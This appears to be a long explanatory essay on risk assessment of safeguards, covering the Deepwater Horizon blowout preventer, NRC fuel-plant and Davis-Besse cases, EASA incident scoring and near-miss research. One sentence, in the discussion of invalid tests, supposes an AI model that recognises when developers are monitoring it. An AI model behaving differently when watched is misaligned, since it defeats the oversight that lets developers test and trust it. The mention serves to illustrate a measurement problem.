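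effective compression = squeezing force + (inside pressure × inner area) − (outside pressure × outer area)

The pipe buckles once this total exceeds what its stiffness can resist. A 5½-inch drill pipe has an inner cross-section of roughly 18 square inches, so each extra 1,000 psi inside bends the pipe as much as squeezing its ends together with about 18,000 pounds of force. When the pipe rams sealed the well, the pressure measured at the rig rose by about 4,500 psi, equivalent to about 80,000 pounds of force. The pressure outside the pipe was falling above the rams as gas and mud escaped onto the rig.

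A third theory was that the pipe's own weight had bent it after the explosion destroyed its support on the rig. For this to happen, the closed pipe rams would have had to grip the pipe and carry about 178,000 pounds. Informal reports from the field suggested they could hold only 10,000 to 30,000 pounds. The CSB considered this theory unlikely but could not rule it out, because neither BP nor Cameron, the manufacturer, supplied the performance data the CSB had asked for.

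The two investigations compare as follows:

| Question | Det Norske Veritas | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the blind shear ram not seal? | Off-centre pipe blocked it | Off-centre pipe blocked it |
| What bent the pipe? | The upward force of the flow | Mainly the pressure difference after the pipe rams closed |
| When did the ram close? | Probably 22 April, possibly 20 April | Probably 20 April |
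| What was wrong with the blue pod? | Its battery was too weak in tests | Faulty wiring had drained its battery before the accident |
| Did the yellow pod work on the night? | Tests were inconsistent | Probably, because a flat battery offset the wrong wiring |

Both explanations of the bending depend on the closed pipe rams, so the blind shear ram was not independent of them. If the CSB is right, the blind shear ram also did harm. The pipe rams had sealed the well by 9:47 p.m., and minutes later the blades punctured the pipe and let the oil and gas flow again. Layer of protection analysis cannot represent a safeguard that increases risk, because the highest failure probability it can assign is 1, which leaves the risk unchanged.

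### What the recovered device could not settle

The examinations were most reliable where the physical evidence had not changed. Investigators could tell from the bent and cut steel where the pipe had been when the blades met it, and they could still trace the reversed connections in the yellow pod's valve. They could also establish what some parts had done on the night of the blowout. They found the upper pipe rams closed, and there was no documented way for an underwater vehicle to have closed them, so Det Norske Veritas concluded that the rams had closed before the crew tried the emergency disconnect.

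The same reasoning fails for the blind shear ram, because the underwater vehicle triggered it again on 22 April. Video shows the vehicle cutting the plunger, but the blades might already have been partly closed. The vehicles could not directly and quickly check the rams' position, much as the operators at Browns Ferry could not see whether their valve's disc had moved. On 29 April, crews used the casing shear ram to cut the pipe below, which changed the path of the flow through the preventer.

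The batteries' later condition was even weaker evidence of their state on the night of the blowout. Their charge depended on temperature, use and the months since April, and the first full test of the yellow pod may have run one of them flat. Early checks on the salvage vessel put no load on the batteries, and without a load a weak battery can recover enough voltage to look healthy. Crews had also replaced the yellow pod's faulty valve and sent the pod back down to help stop the spill, so investigators later had to reinstall the original valve and test it in a repaired pod.

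The agency's conclusion did not end the disagreement. In the litigation over the spill, most of the technical experts believed that both pods had failed on 20 April and that the ram had first closed two days later. Some also thought that the pipe was still near the centre when the deadman should have fired. If they are right, a charged battery or a correctly wired valve could have let the ram seal the well. But if the pipe had already buckled by 9:47 p.m., even perfect maintenance of the pods would have made no difference. How much credit the ram deserves for that night therefore depends on when the pipe bent, which the recovered steel does not show.

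Testing the pods before the preventer was lowered to the seabed could have established more about them than the examinations did afterwards. The CSB found that neither the yellow pod's valve nor the blue pod's wiring could have passed the manufacturer's factory acceptance tests. Routine operation was no substitute for such tests. A second valve in the yellow pod had the same wiring fault and helped to control an annular preventer in everyday drilling, yet the rig's daily reports mention no problem with that preventer's closing pressure. The industry has since introduced tests of the deadman, but the CSB warned that these could still miss the faults it had found. Any one of the four computers can close the ram, so a successful test of the whole system shows only that at least one of them works.

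## When the assumptions behind a past failure change

US regulations did not require anyone to test the automatic trigger on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer. Elsewhere, companies leave safeguards untested because the risk estimate meets its limit without them, so there is little reason to pay for tests. If a later discovery raises the estimate or tightens the limit, the assessor will need to credit those safeguards but will have no evidence of how well they work.

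Suppose a dangerous upset occurs once in ten years. One safeguard against it has a long test record and a failure probability of 0.005. Nobody has tested the second, and engineers disagree about it, but its supporters put its failure probability at 0.1. The company must keep the frequency of any resulting accident below once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 per year.

- With the proven safeguard alone: 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or 5 in 10,000
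- With both safeguards: 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 per year, or 5 in 100,000

Both results meet the limit, so the engineers can leave their disagreement unresolved. Then a new study shows that the accident would kill people rather than injure them, and the limit tightens to one in 10,000 years. The estimate is now five times the limit without the contested safeguard and half the limit with it. Whether the risk is acceptable now depends entirely on a safeguard that nobody had reason to test before.

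Other changes can have the same effect:

| What changes | Limit | Proven safeguard alone | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 2,000: passes | 1 in 20,000: passes |
| The accident would be more severe | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 2,000: fails | 1 in 20,000: passes |
| The upset occurs every year | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 200: fails | 1 in 2,000: passes |
| Tests missed faults in the proven safeguard, which really fails 0.05 of the time | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 200: fails | 1 in 2,000: passes |
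| The proven safeguard cannot stop this version of the accident | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10: fails | 1 in 100: fails |

In the second row, the contested safeguard could have a failure probability as high as 0.2 and still meet the new limit. Fourteen successful tests in a row would show with 95% confidence that it does. The company could have run those tests cheaply at any time, whereas after an accident the equipment may be damaged or altered, and tests may no longer show what it could have done before.

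### Which assumptions change

A higher estimate of an accident's severity can tighten the limit on its likelihood, even if nothing at the plant changes. At US fuel facilities, a radiation dose to a worker is an intermediate consequence at 25 rem or more and a high consequence at 100 rem or more. In NRC's general tables, accidents with intermediate consequences must be rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year, and those with high consequences rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year. If a revised calculation raises a worker's possible dose from 90 to 110 rem, the limit becomes ten times stricter.

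The hazard may also be larger than anyone thought, for example because more material has collected in a vessel. This can make an accident more severe and overwhelm a safeguard designed for a smaller hazard. The expected frequency of demands on the safeguard can rise when a plant gets busier, or when engineers learn that a pipe or vessel is weaker than they had assumed.

Sometimes the physical behaviour differs from what the analysis predicted, as at the plant whose aluminium propane tanks were more likely to explode in a fire than its analysts had assumed. In another of NRC's examples, a plant connects a new pump to a tank of uranium solution. Safety staff first decide that an existing analysis of "reverse flow" covers the connection. They then examine the pump's characteristics, the flow path, the quantity and possible concentration of the solution, and the location of the safeguards against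 reverse flow, and find that the analysis does not apply. The plant had justified those safeguards for a different accident sequence.

Finally, a test may turn out to have been invalid, as with the gas detector that a technician calibrated with expired gas. AI developers would have the same problem if they learned that a model could recognise when they were monitoring it.

### When a doubt becomes a discovery

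Fuel plants must report serious problems within one hour or 24 hours. Under NRC guidance, that period starts when a "cognizant individual" observes or learns of a condition that is significant for safety. A cognizant individual is anyone whose position or experience should enable them to understand that the condition harms safety.

The one-hour period begins at discovery, which requires more than a doubt. In the propane case, discovery came when staff determined that the analysis was deficient and that the plant therefore failed to meet its safety requirements, not when a worker first questioned the analysis. The same was true of the pump. This gives a plant time to investigate, but it could also reward a slow investigation, so NRC expects the pace of the evaluation to match the possible danger. A licensee that can't tell whether the one-hour rule applies should assume that it does.

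One event can have two times of discovery. In the uranium hexafluoride leak described earlier, the first came when the worker realised that he might have been exposed. The nasal smears then gave the plant reasonable grounds not to report. Urine samples later showed that he had taken in uranium, and NRC counted that as a new discovery.

### Uranium in the scrubber at Columbia

Westinghouse makes reactor fuel at a plant near Columbia, South Carolina, where a scrubber washes gases and dust out of the exhaust air from several processes. In 2016 the scrubber was found to contain far more uranium than the plant's safety analysis had allowed for, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016).

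Westinghouse had assumed that little uranium would reach the scrubber and that most of it would dissolve in water. It limited the uranium in the scrubber's inlet section to 29 kg, the smallest amount that could sustain a chain reaction in the most dangerous shape and mixture with water. Design features of the ducts were supposed to keep uranium out. If some got in, the plant relied on water sprays, an annual visual inspection and monthly samples of the scrubber's water.

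Two safeguards, the sprays and the water samples, depended on the wrong assumption that the uranium would dissolve. Most of it did not, so the sprays could not wash it away and the samples could not show how much had settled. The spray nozzles in the inlet section also pointed the wrong way.

Westinghouse revised its judgement several times as it learned more:

| Date in 2016 | What staff found | What Westinghouse concluded or did |
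|---|---|---|
| Late April | About 20 kg of deposit fell from the top of the inlet section | A process engineer expected it to dissolve |
| 28 May | More deposit in the centre of the inlet | Safety staff said it did not challenge the safety analysis |
| 30 May to 2 June | 197 kg of material, with high uranium readings | Staff did not pursue the readings, and the plant restarted the scrubber |
| 13 to 14 July | All 36 buckets of material were 40 to 50% uranium | The plant shut down the scrubber and reported that an accident had been only "unlikely" |
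| 16 to 20 July | About 5 kg more uranium had collected in six weeks | The plant restarted with more frequent cleaning but did not check the packing further inside |
| 28 to 31 July | The packing might also have exceeded its limit | The plant shut down again and reported that no designated safeguard had been able to do its job |

The inlet section had contained about 87 kg of uranium, three times the limit. NRC learned in late August that a pipe elbow might also have exceeded its own limit, according to *More incidents at Westinghouse fuel plant* in the trade journal NEI Magazine.

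The NRC found that Westinghouse had enough information on 2 June to know that it had exceeded the limit and that its safeguards were insufficient. Westinghouse should have reported this within an hour but took six weeks. The plant's managers did not know about the problem until July, although a criticality safety engineer and the manager of the criticality safety group had received the first readings on 30 May.

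The six-week run also shows that even a perfect annual inspection would have come too late. If uranium kept collecting at 5 kg every six weeks, the inlet section would reach 29 kg after about eight months.

NRC found no other controls or process conditions that could have provided a further barrier. Westinghouse nevertheless maintained in its notification, reproduced by the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2017), that the "actual configuration remained safe at all times". A later analysis for the company put the scrubber's multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, at about 0.89. A chain reaction sustains itself at 1. The analysis suggested that it would have taken another 310 kg of uranium to reach the licence limit of 0.98.

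NRC agreed that the material could not have sustained a chain reaction as found, but considered the margin uncertain, mainly because the data on the material's composition were incomplete or contradictory. Westinghouse had modelled the deposit as a compound of about 57% uranium, while samples averaged 41%. It had also assumed a lower enrichment than the plant's average for that year. NRC called the modelled shape conservative, but the model covered only the deposit as staff had found it, mostly lying in a trough that gave it a safe shape. Pressure washing had probably moved it there, "by luck and not by design". NRC calculated that there was enough material for a chain reaction if it had been heaped into a mound.

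The analysis could therefore show that no accident was under way when staff opened the scrubber, but it could not establish the deposit's shape in earlier months. Nothing at the plant had ensured that the deposit would end up in the trough.

The NRC also reviewed its own oversight. Lochbaum (2017), in *Kudos to NRC for Lessons-Learned Review at Columbia Fuel Fabrication Facility*, reports that the agency had given less attention to items it considered low risk. The review team accepted this as a sensible use of limited staff but recommended ways to check that such items really were low risk. Without such checks, a mistaken low-risk rating can go unnoticed because the item is inspected less.

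### Three defects at Davis-Besse

At Columbia, one wrong assumption undermined several safeguards. Staff at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found three separate defects in 2002, and each made the others more serious.

The first came to light in February and March. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only the stainless steel lining held the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the leak had probably lasted six to eight years.

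In September, the plant's owner determined that loose coatings and debris could have blocked the emergency sump at the bottom of the building. After a large leak, pumps first cool the reactor with water from a tank, then draw spilled water from the sump when the tank runs low. In October, it was discovered that debris in this water could also destroy the high-pressure pumps, because the water lubricated one of their bearings. The defect in the pumps had existed since the plant started up.

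NRC's models had long put the sump's failure probability at 1 in 20,000, a figure from a 1989 study. A 1975 study had used 1 in a million, with almost no explanation, and found that changing the number a hundredfold made no difference to the result. The same was true in the Davis-Besse model. Large leaks were so unlikely that the sump's reliability did not affect the result, just as the contested safeguard's reliability did not in the worked example.

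The corroded head changed that. NRC raised the estimated frequency of a large leak from 5 in a million per year to about 0.03. It also raised the sump's failure probability in such a leak to 0.2, the middle of a range from 0.1 to 0.4. It allowed a 20% chance that the pumps would keep working even if the blockage reduced the pressure at their inlets below the required margin. For this sequence alone, the risk was roughly

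0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, or about 1 in 200 for the year

The NRC's full model gave 0.0044. With the old values for both the leak and the sump, the same calculation gives less than one accident in a billion years.

The NRC considered other ways to save the reactor but gave them no credit. Operators could have tried to refill the tank using a procedure meant for a different kind of accident, but nobody had trained them to use it for a blocked sump or analysed whether it would work. They could not have flushed the sump clear because there was no flow path for it.

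The results show how much the defects depended on each other:

| Defects included | Added chance of core damage over one year |
|---|---|
| Sump only | About 1 in a million |
| High-pressure pumps only | About 3 in a million |
| Vessel head only | About 6 in 10,000 |
| Vessel head and pumps | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Vessel head and sump | About 5 in 1,000 |
| All three | About 6 in 1,000 |

The three separate estimates add up to only about 6 in 10,000, a tenth of the combined figure. NRC had rated the defects separately, with the head red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. The best estimate for the sump was in the white range, but NRC considered the uncertainty large enough to justify a yellow rating. NRC's assumptions about the sump remained the largest source of uncertainty in the combined result.

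NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gave a more reassuring account. It stated that the emergency cooling systems could handle a break 20 times the size of the degraded area. It also called sump blockage unlikely to be a significant threat, partly because there was little fibrous material near the head. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since a 20% chance of failure is still "unlikely". But the size comparison shows only what the systems could do if they worked, while the later analysis also considered their condition.

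### New evidence and hindsight

Assessors need to know what was true at the time, even if nobody found out until later. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) gives the example of a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly and does not need one of its backup cooling systems. Twenty days later, that system fails a test, and engineers find that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. The test is new evidence about the past, so analysts include the failure when they estimate the risk of the shutdown.

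A reassessment of risk can therefore use later measurements and tests, and newly understood physics, as long as they show what the plant was like at the time. Under the rules on uncredited controls, it can also count suitable safeguards that nobody had linked to the accident. It cannot count improvements made afterwards, so the more frequent cleaning that Westinghouse introduced in July 2016 does not count towards the scrubber's safety in May.

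The harmless outcome should not count as proof of safety either. The NRC knew that the lining at Davis-Besse had held, but its calculation did not treat this as certain. Experts estimated how large the cavity might have been a year before the discovery and how long the flaws had been developing. Analysts combined these estimates with possible growth rates to simulate the year many times and find the runs in which the lining would have burst. Their figures add up to about a one in five chance of a leak of some size from the cavity.

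Reassessment has practical limits. NRC's precursor analysts look back at most one year for overlapping failures and do not redo a completed analysis. If a plant later reports another defect, they consider the overlap only as part of the new case, and only if the new report passes the initial screening.

Whether people acted reasonably is a separate question, which depends on what they knew or should have found out. NRC had allowed Davis-Besse to keep running until 16 February 2002, despite possible cracks in the nozzles that pass through the vessel head. NRC later estimated the risk from six weeks of operation with those cracks alone at about 6 in a million. Six weeks' share of the combined risk from all three defects is about 700 in a million, more than 100 times as much. NRC argued that the cracks found in March matched its assumptions and so confirmed its decision, since it had not known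 about the corrosion. This fairly defends the estimate for the cracks, but it does not show whether anybody should have found the corrosion earlier.

Some warning signs were visible at the time. In 1999 the plant had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits from its air coolers nine times, after several years when they had needed no cleaning. The owner, FirstEnergy, thought the deposits were reddish-brown because the coolers were corroding. According to NEI Magazine, it later acknowledged that staff had recognised the individual problems but not what they meant together. FirstEnergy had also postponed a modification to improve access to the structure above the vessel head. When NRC checked after the discovery, every other operator of a reactor from the same manufacturer had made this change.

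By contrast, the US Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* treats the corrosion at Davis-Besse as more of a first-of-a-kind event than the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, where earlier damage looked like an obvious warning in hindsight. The evidence seems to justify criticising FirstEnergy for not looking more closely, but not claiming that the company should have predicted a cavity of that size.

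The case against Westinghouse depends less on hindsight. In March 2015, its inspectors had recorded 64 kg of material in the ducts leading to the scrubber. Staff were supposed to tell the criticality safety group about anything more than a light dusting, but the written procedures required this only above 19 kg. Even the 64 kg finding did not reach the group. NRC also found that the company had not effectively corrected the problems behind a 2004 event, in which uranium built up in the plant's incinerator. A 2014 audit had checked that staff copied the ventilation safeguards correctly from one document to another, but not whether the safeguards worked.

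Even so, NRC issued no fine or citation. In August 2017 it instead accepted the company's commitments to improve, according to NEI Magazine.

### When the danger turns out to be smaller

New evidence can also make an event less significant. On 22 April 2026, staff at the same Columbia plant were inspecting pipes that drain cooling water from a furnace when they found about nine fuel pellets stuck in scale and two more further along. Nobody had expected pellets there. Westinghouse stopped the inspection and reported a possible unanalysed condition the next day.

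The company then inspected more of the piping with cameras, calculated how the water flowed and assessed whether uranium could build up. It concluded that a chain reaction was not credible and withdrew the report, according to the notices reproduced in WISE Uranium Project's *Westinghouse Electric Co. Columbia nuclear fuel plant, South Carolina (USA)*. NRC published the withdrawal on 1 May.

The licensee with the gas detector had withdrawn its report because the safeguard turned out to work. Westinghouse instead concluded that there was no credible accident to guard against, so it did not need to credit any safeguard. Its conclusion therefore depends less on untested equipment and more on its estimate of how much uranium could collect, the kind of estimate it had got wrong with the scrubber. The camera inspection is better evidence than the assumption it had relied on for the scrubber. The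 campaign group SRS Watch, in *Unanalyzed Condition* (2026), was not satisfied and called on NRC to demand a full assessment of how many pellets had gone down the drain.

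## Who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing

SRS Watch wanted Westinghouse to establish how many fuel pellets had gone down the drain at Columbia, whereas Westinghouse considered a camera inspection and some calculations sufficient. Assessors still have to enter a figure for a safeguard when the evidence runs out, and that figure depends on who has to prove what. They use three defaults:

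- No credit: the safeguard counts as certain to fail until the operator shows that it would have worked.
- Presumed credit: the safeguard counts as working, with its usual failure probability, until somebody shows that it had failed.
- Weighted credit: the assessor estimates how likely the safeguard was to work from whatever evidence exists, however thin.

Take the relief valve without inspection records from the discussion of protection layers. Suppose that an upset ended harmlessly before the valve had to open, and that the valve was the last protection left. A relief valve in good order fails to open 1 time in 100. From experience with neglected valves, an engineer puts the chance that this one had corroded shut at 30%. The weighted estimate of its failure probability is

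0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307, or about 0.31

An assessor who gives no credit enters 1 instead, and one who presumes credit enters 0.01, although both know the same facts about the valve.

The NRC uses all three defaults. At fuel facilities, its inspectors give no credit to anything the licensee cannot justify, but once a control qualifies, they weight its credit by its upkeep. At power reactors, a component that never had to act generally keeps its usual failure probability. This credit is presumed, though years of test data support it.

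### The argument against crediting luck

The argument for giving no credit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever an accident did not happen, some physical fact explains why.
2. A fact that nobody ensured could have been otherwise.
3. Significance should measure protection, not luck.
4. Therefore, a fact that nobody ensured earns no credit.

The NRC states the first premise and the conclusion in its manual for fuel-facility inspectors. The other two premises are a reconstruction of the reasoning that connects them.

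It is hard to dispute that every near miss ended harmlessly because of some physical fact. An operator can therefore always find such a fact afterwards, so finding one does not show that the plant was well protected rather than lucky. But the premise covers only facts that helped to prevent the accident, such as the nearly empty tank. The relief valve never opened, so it does not explain the outcome. To apply the argument to the valve, an assessor has to assume that an unverified safeguard is no better than a condition that nobody took steps to ensure. That assumption is plausible for a valve that nobody has inspected in ten years, but much less so for one that the plant inspected last year because of a different accident, and inspectors may in fact credit such a valve.

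The second premise is true if "could have been otherwise" means that another outcome was possible, but a possible outcome can be very unlikely. Suppose the plant's records show that the tank holds enough material for an accident on 1 day in 20. Nobody ensured that it would be nearly empty on the day of the failure, yet the chance that it would hold enough for an accident was only 0.05. The NRC refuses credit for a small quantity if much larger amounts are routinely present or if the plant's procedures allow them. In the first case the small amount was luck, but in the second it was fairly predictable if the plant has not had a large amount in 20 years.

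A defender of the premise can reply that habits change without notice. The plant could double its output next month, and nobody would have to consider how that affected the tank. This is a good reason not to rely on the tank in future. It matters less when judging how significant a past failure was, because that failure happened while the plant was still running in the old way.

The third premise concerns the purpose of a significance rating. If two plants make the same mistake and only one has an accident, because its tank happened to be full, their protection was equally poor. A regulator that acted against only that plant would be rewarding the other for its luck. An assessor can keep luck out of the rating by averaging over the days on which the mistake could have happened, which gives both plants a 0.05 chance of an accident, or by assuming the worst day, which gives both a chance of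 1. Because averaging already treats the two plants alike, the premise does not support the conclusion that assessors must assume the worst case.

The argument therefore shows that an assessor should not treat a lucky circumstance as certain to recur, but not that the circumstance deserves no credit. The better case for giving no credit is practical, because the licensee runs the plant and could have set a limit on the tank's contents in advance, probably at little cost. Inspectors would also have little time for anything else if they had to estimate the odds of every favourable circumstance a company could think of. The NRC accordingly puts the burden of justification on the licensee. It also asks its inspectors for the "most realistic" determination of significance but tells them to be conservative when uncertain, and these instructions conflict whenever evidence is missing.

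### Objections to giving no credit

Refusing to credit a safeguard is itself a judgement, because it assigns a failure probability of 1, which nobody believes for the relief valve. Supporters can answer that the 1 is only an upper bound. An upper bound is honest if the assessor labels it as one, but comparing it with a best estimate is misleading.

Suppose a second plant also had a near miss, and its last remaining safeguard was an operator action that fails in half of all drills. With no credit for the valve, the first plant scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the regulator sends its investigators to the first. With weighted credit, the scores are 0.31 and 0.5, so the investigators go to the second. Giving the valve no credit therefore sends investigators to the better-protected plant because its paperwork is worse.

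The first plant can correct its score by testing the valve, and the high score gives it a reason to do so. An operator cannot correct its score this way if its equipment burned in the incident or if it relied on a crew to improvise.

Assessors can also report a range, which for the valve would be 0.01 to 1 with a best estimate of 0.31. Readers would then see that almost the whole result depends on that one valve. If the entire range falls into one enforcement category, the missing evidence does not affect the decision. At Browns Ferry, the finding stayed red even with generous credit for improvised cooling. If the range covers several categories, the regulator still needs a default for choosing one. For the sump at Davis-Besse, NRC chose the more serious colour.

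Another objection is that some facts of nature are more dependable than any maintenance programme. A vessel that stands 30 feet above a pool of solution will still stand there if the plant loses its records. The NRC recognises this in its exception for the natural and credible course of events. In its double-contingency table, it rates an automatic valve or similar device "not unlikely" when that is the only protection left. The rating improves to "unlikely" if the accident also needs a second, independent change that the natural course of events opposes. Under this exception, physical law can make a fact dependable, as a licensee's controls can. This weakens the second premise, because the dependability of a fact then matters more than whether anyone ensured it.

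### Presumed credit in European aviation

European aviation authorities presume credit when they score incidents by the barriers that remained. The points come from a fixed list of eight barriers, each with a weight, as EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* sets out (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency):

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
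| Tactical planning | 2 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| Warning systems | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections | 1 |
| Low energy (only for ground damage, excursions and injuries) | 1 |

The scheme has six labels for a barrier: "stopped", "remaining known", "remaining assumed", "failed known", "failed assumed" and "not applicable". Only the first three earn points, and "remaining assumed" earns as many as "remaining known". Barriers that came before the one that stopped the incident earn no points.

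Suppose an airliner with more than 100 seats is on a collision course with another aircraft. A warning system alerts the crew, who turn away in time. More than 100 people could have died, so the severity is X, the highest. The warning system earns 3 points for stopping the incident. Two barriers remained beyond it, late recovery and protections, and nobody knows whether either would have worked:

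| Late recovery and protections | Sum of weights | Risk score | Colour | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumed to remain | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| One assumed to remain, one assumed to have failed | 3 + 1 = 4 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |
| Both assumed to have failed | 3 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |

The incident stays yellow only if the assessor assumes that both barriers remained. Because "protections" includes providence, an assessor may have to assume good luck to keep the incident out of the red category, though an NRC inspector would not be allowed to credit that luck.

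Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation to a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, recommends investigating red incidents immediately and treats yellow ones only as candidates for investigation.

Providence, or luck, earns little credit, however. The numerical value changes tenfold for every two points, so one point reduces it by a factor of about three on average. If the values are read as relative probabilities, providence gets about as much credit as a safeguard that fails one time in three. The presumption matters more for a warning system, whose 3 points reduce the value by a factor of about 30. The system earns the same 3 points whether technicians checked it that morning or the assessor merely assumes its condition.

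The European Commission does not explain in the regulation why known and assumed barriers count equally, but its aims suggest a reason. It wants authorities across the EU to classify incidents the same way, identify those that need rapid action and compare types of risk using combined data. Many incident reports will contain little about barriers that nobody needed. If assessors marked all those barriers as failed, many minor incidents would score as badly as dangerous ones. The NRC inspector, by contrast, examines one licensee and can ask it for maintenance records.

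Combining data also makes the assumptions more influential, because one near-collision scored at 10,000 counts as much as ten scored at 1,000. An authority whose assessors tended to assume failure could appear to have far more risk than its neighbours, even with identical incidents. The regulation allows an assessor to mark a barrier "failed assumed" with no information, and has no rule for choosing between that and "remaining assumed". If authorities keep the labels, though, analysts can reverse the assumptions and see how much the totals change.

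An older aviation method, the Event Risk Classification, was stricter about luck. Chakib also describes this method, in which an assessor rates the remaining barriers together as effective, limited, minimal or not effective. The lowest rating applies if the accident happened, or if only "pure luck or exceptional skills" prevented it. Excluding exceptional skill makes sense because the next crew might not have it, just as they might not have luck. The European scheme follows the older method's core principles but gives one point for providence.

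### How people judge near misses

An assessor who may choose between "remaining assumed" and "failed assumed" must judge a near miss without being swayed by its harmless outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) examined whether people do this by asking students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance averted the failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and both better than the one whose mission failed.

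In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. In one experiment, according to their online supplement, both groups received the same failure data, but one also read a single paragraph about near misses. That group felt safer, though its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

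A harmless outcome is weak evidence of safety, so slightly lowering the estimate of the risk can be reasonable. Foam debris struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the strike that doomed Columbia in 2003, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Even if all such strikes were equally dangerous, seven harmless ones in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 35% chance of disaster from each strike.

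The same researchers extended their work to natural hazards in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), which argued that near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of risk. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that their studies covered both professional risk experts and the general public, and that people who had experienced a near miss took fewer precautions. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, which depends largely on whether people take it as a sign that the system is resilient or vulnerable. A score assumes resilience if it presumes credit for the safeguard, and vulnerability if it gives no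 credit.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2008 experiments, and the evidence from other teams is mixed. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses changed supply and demand for insurance when the results depended on what other people did, but did not change how individuals valued insurance on their own. This does not fit easily with the 2008 finding that near misses change individual choices, although buying insurance is a very different task.

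There is stronger evidence for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8% of patients. In different versions of the story, either he or his physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, though the decision was the same. The bias also appeared among participants who said that the outcome should not count.

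Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, came closer to the work of an accident investigator. They showed 212 people, 41 of them experts in patient safety or incident investigation, three fictional hospital incidents together with the investigators' findings. They varied only the harm to the patient:

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
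|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Responsibility of the staff | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The bias was weaker among the experts but did not disappear. Six of the 41 chose a punitive recommendation when the patient suffered little or no harm, and ten did when the patient died. The participants volunteered through social media. The patient's outcome had a small effect on their judgments of responsibility and a larger effect on how important they thought it was to investigate. The second effect matters more here because a near miss that nobody investigates produces no evidence about its remaining safeguards.

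These experiments support the premise that an incident should not be rated less significant because of luck, and they are a reason to limit an assessor's freedom to presume credit after a harmless outcome. They do not support giving a safeguard zero credit, because none of them asked participants to estimate a safeguard's failure probability, and an assessor can correct for a bias towards leniency without assuming the worst.

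### What operators will record, test and disclose

The choice of default also affects how much evidence will exist next time. Suppose the owner of the uninspected relief valve can have it tested on a bench that always reveals whether it is stuck. The owner shares the engineer's view that the chance of this is 30%, and will report the result:

| Default | Failure probability on record without a test | After a pass | After a failed test | Average if the owner tests |
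|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Presumed credit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Weighted credit | 0.31 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 |

An owner who cares only about the figure on record will test the valve if the assessor gives no credit, because a test can only improve the figure. Under presumed credit, the owner will avoid the test because it can only make the figure worse. Under weighted credit, the possible gain and loss balance exactly, so the owner needs another reason to pay for the test, such as wanting to know whether the valve works.

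Owners usually know more about their equipment than assessors do, which changes the result for weighted credit. Owners with good valves will test them and publish the passes. Assessors can then infer that owners who publish no results tend to have worse valves, and reduce their credit. If tests are cheap, this continues until weighted credit gives silent owners almost nothing. If a test is expensive or impossible, silence is much weaker evidence of a fault, and the credit should stay closer to the original estimate.

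The burden of proof also affects record-keeping. If assessors presume that a safeguard worked, operators are safest keeping no records, because a record can reveal a fault but cannot raise the credit. If assessors give no credit without evidence, operators have good reason to document every useful safeguard before anything goes wrong. Unless inspectors check the maintenance itself, operators may also produce paperwork for its own sake, because a signed form can earn credit that a working valve with no form does not.

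Owners also choose what to disclose. Under presumed credit, an owner who hides a failed test keeps the figure at 0.01 instead of 1. If the assessor gives no credit, the owner gains nothing by hiding the failure, because the figure is already 1. But an owner can run several tests and report only the passes, so a regulator has to ask for all the results. When Exelon surveyed operators, for example, NRC found the unfavourable answers only in the completed forms.

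Giving no credit also makes every reported near miss look worse, which gives people more reason not to report one. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% correctly recognised a near miss, and 50.7% said they rarely or never reported them. At NASA, staff catalogued near misses better when leaders backed up their talk about safety with action, according to research that BYU News describes. Neither study compared ways of giving credit, so it is an inference that giving no credit reduces reporting. Fuel plants have less choice, because the law requires them to report serious failures, though Westinghouse still took six weeks to report the uranium in its scrubber.

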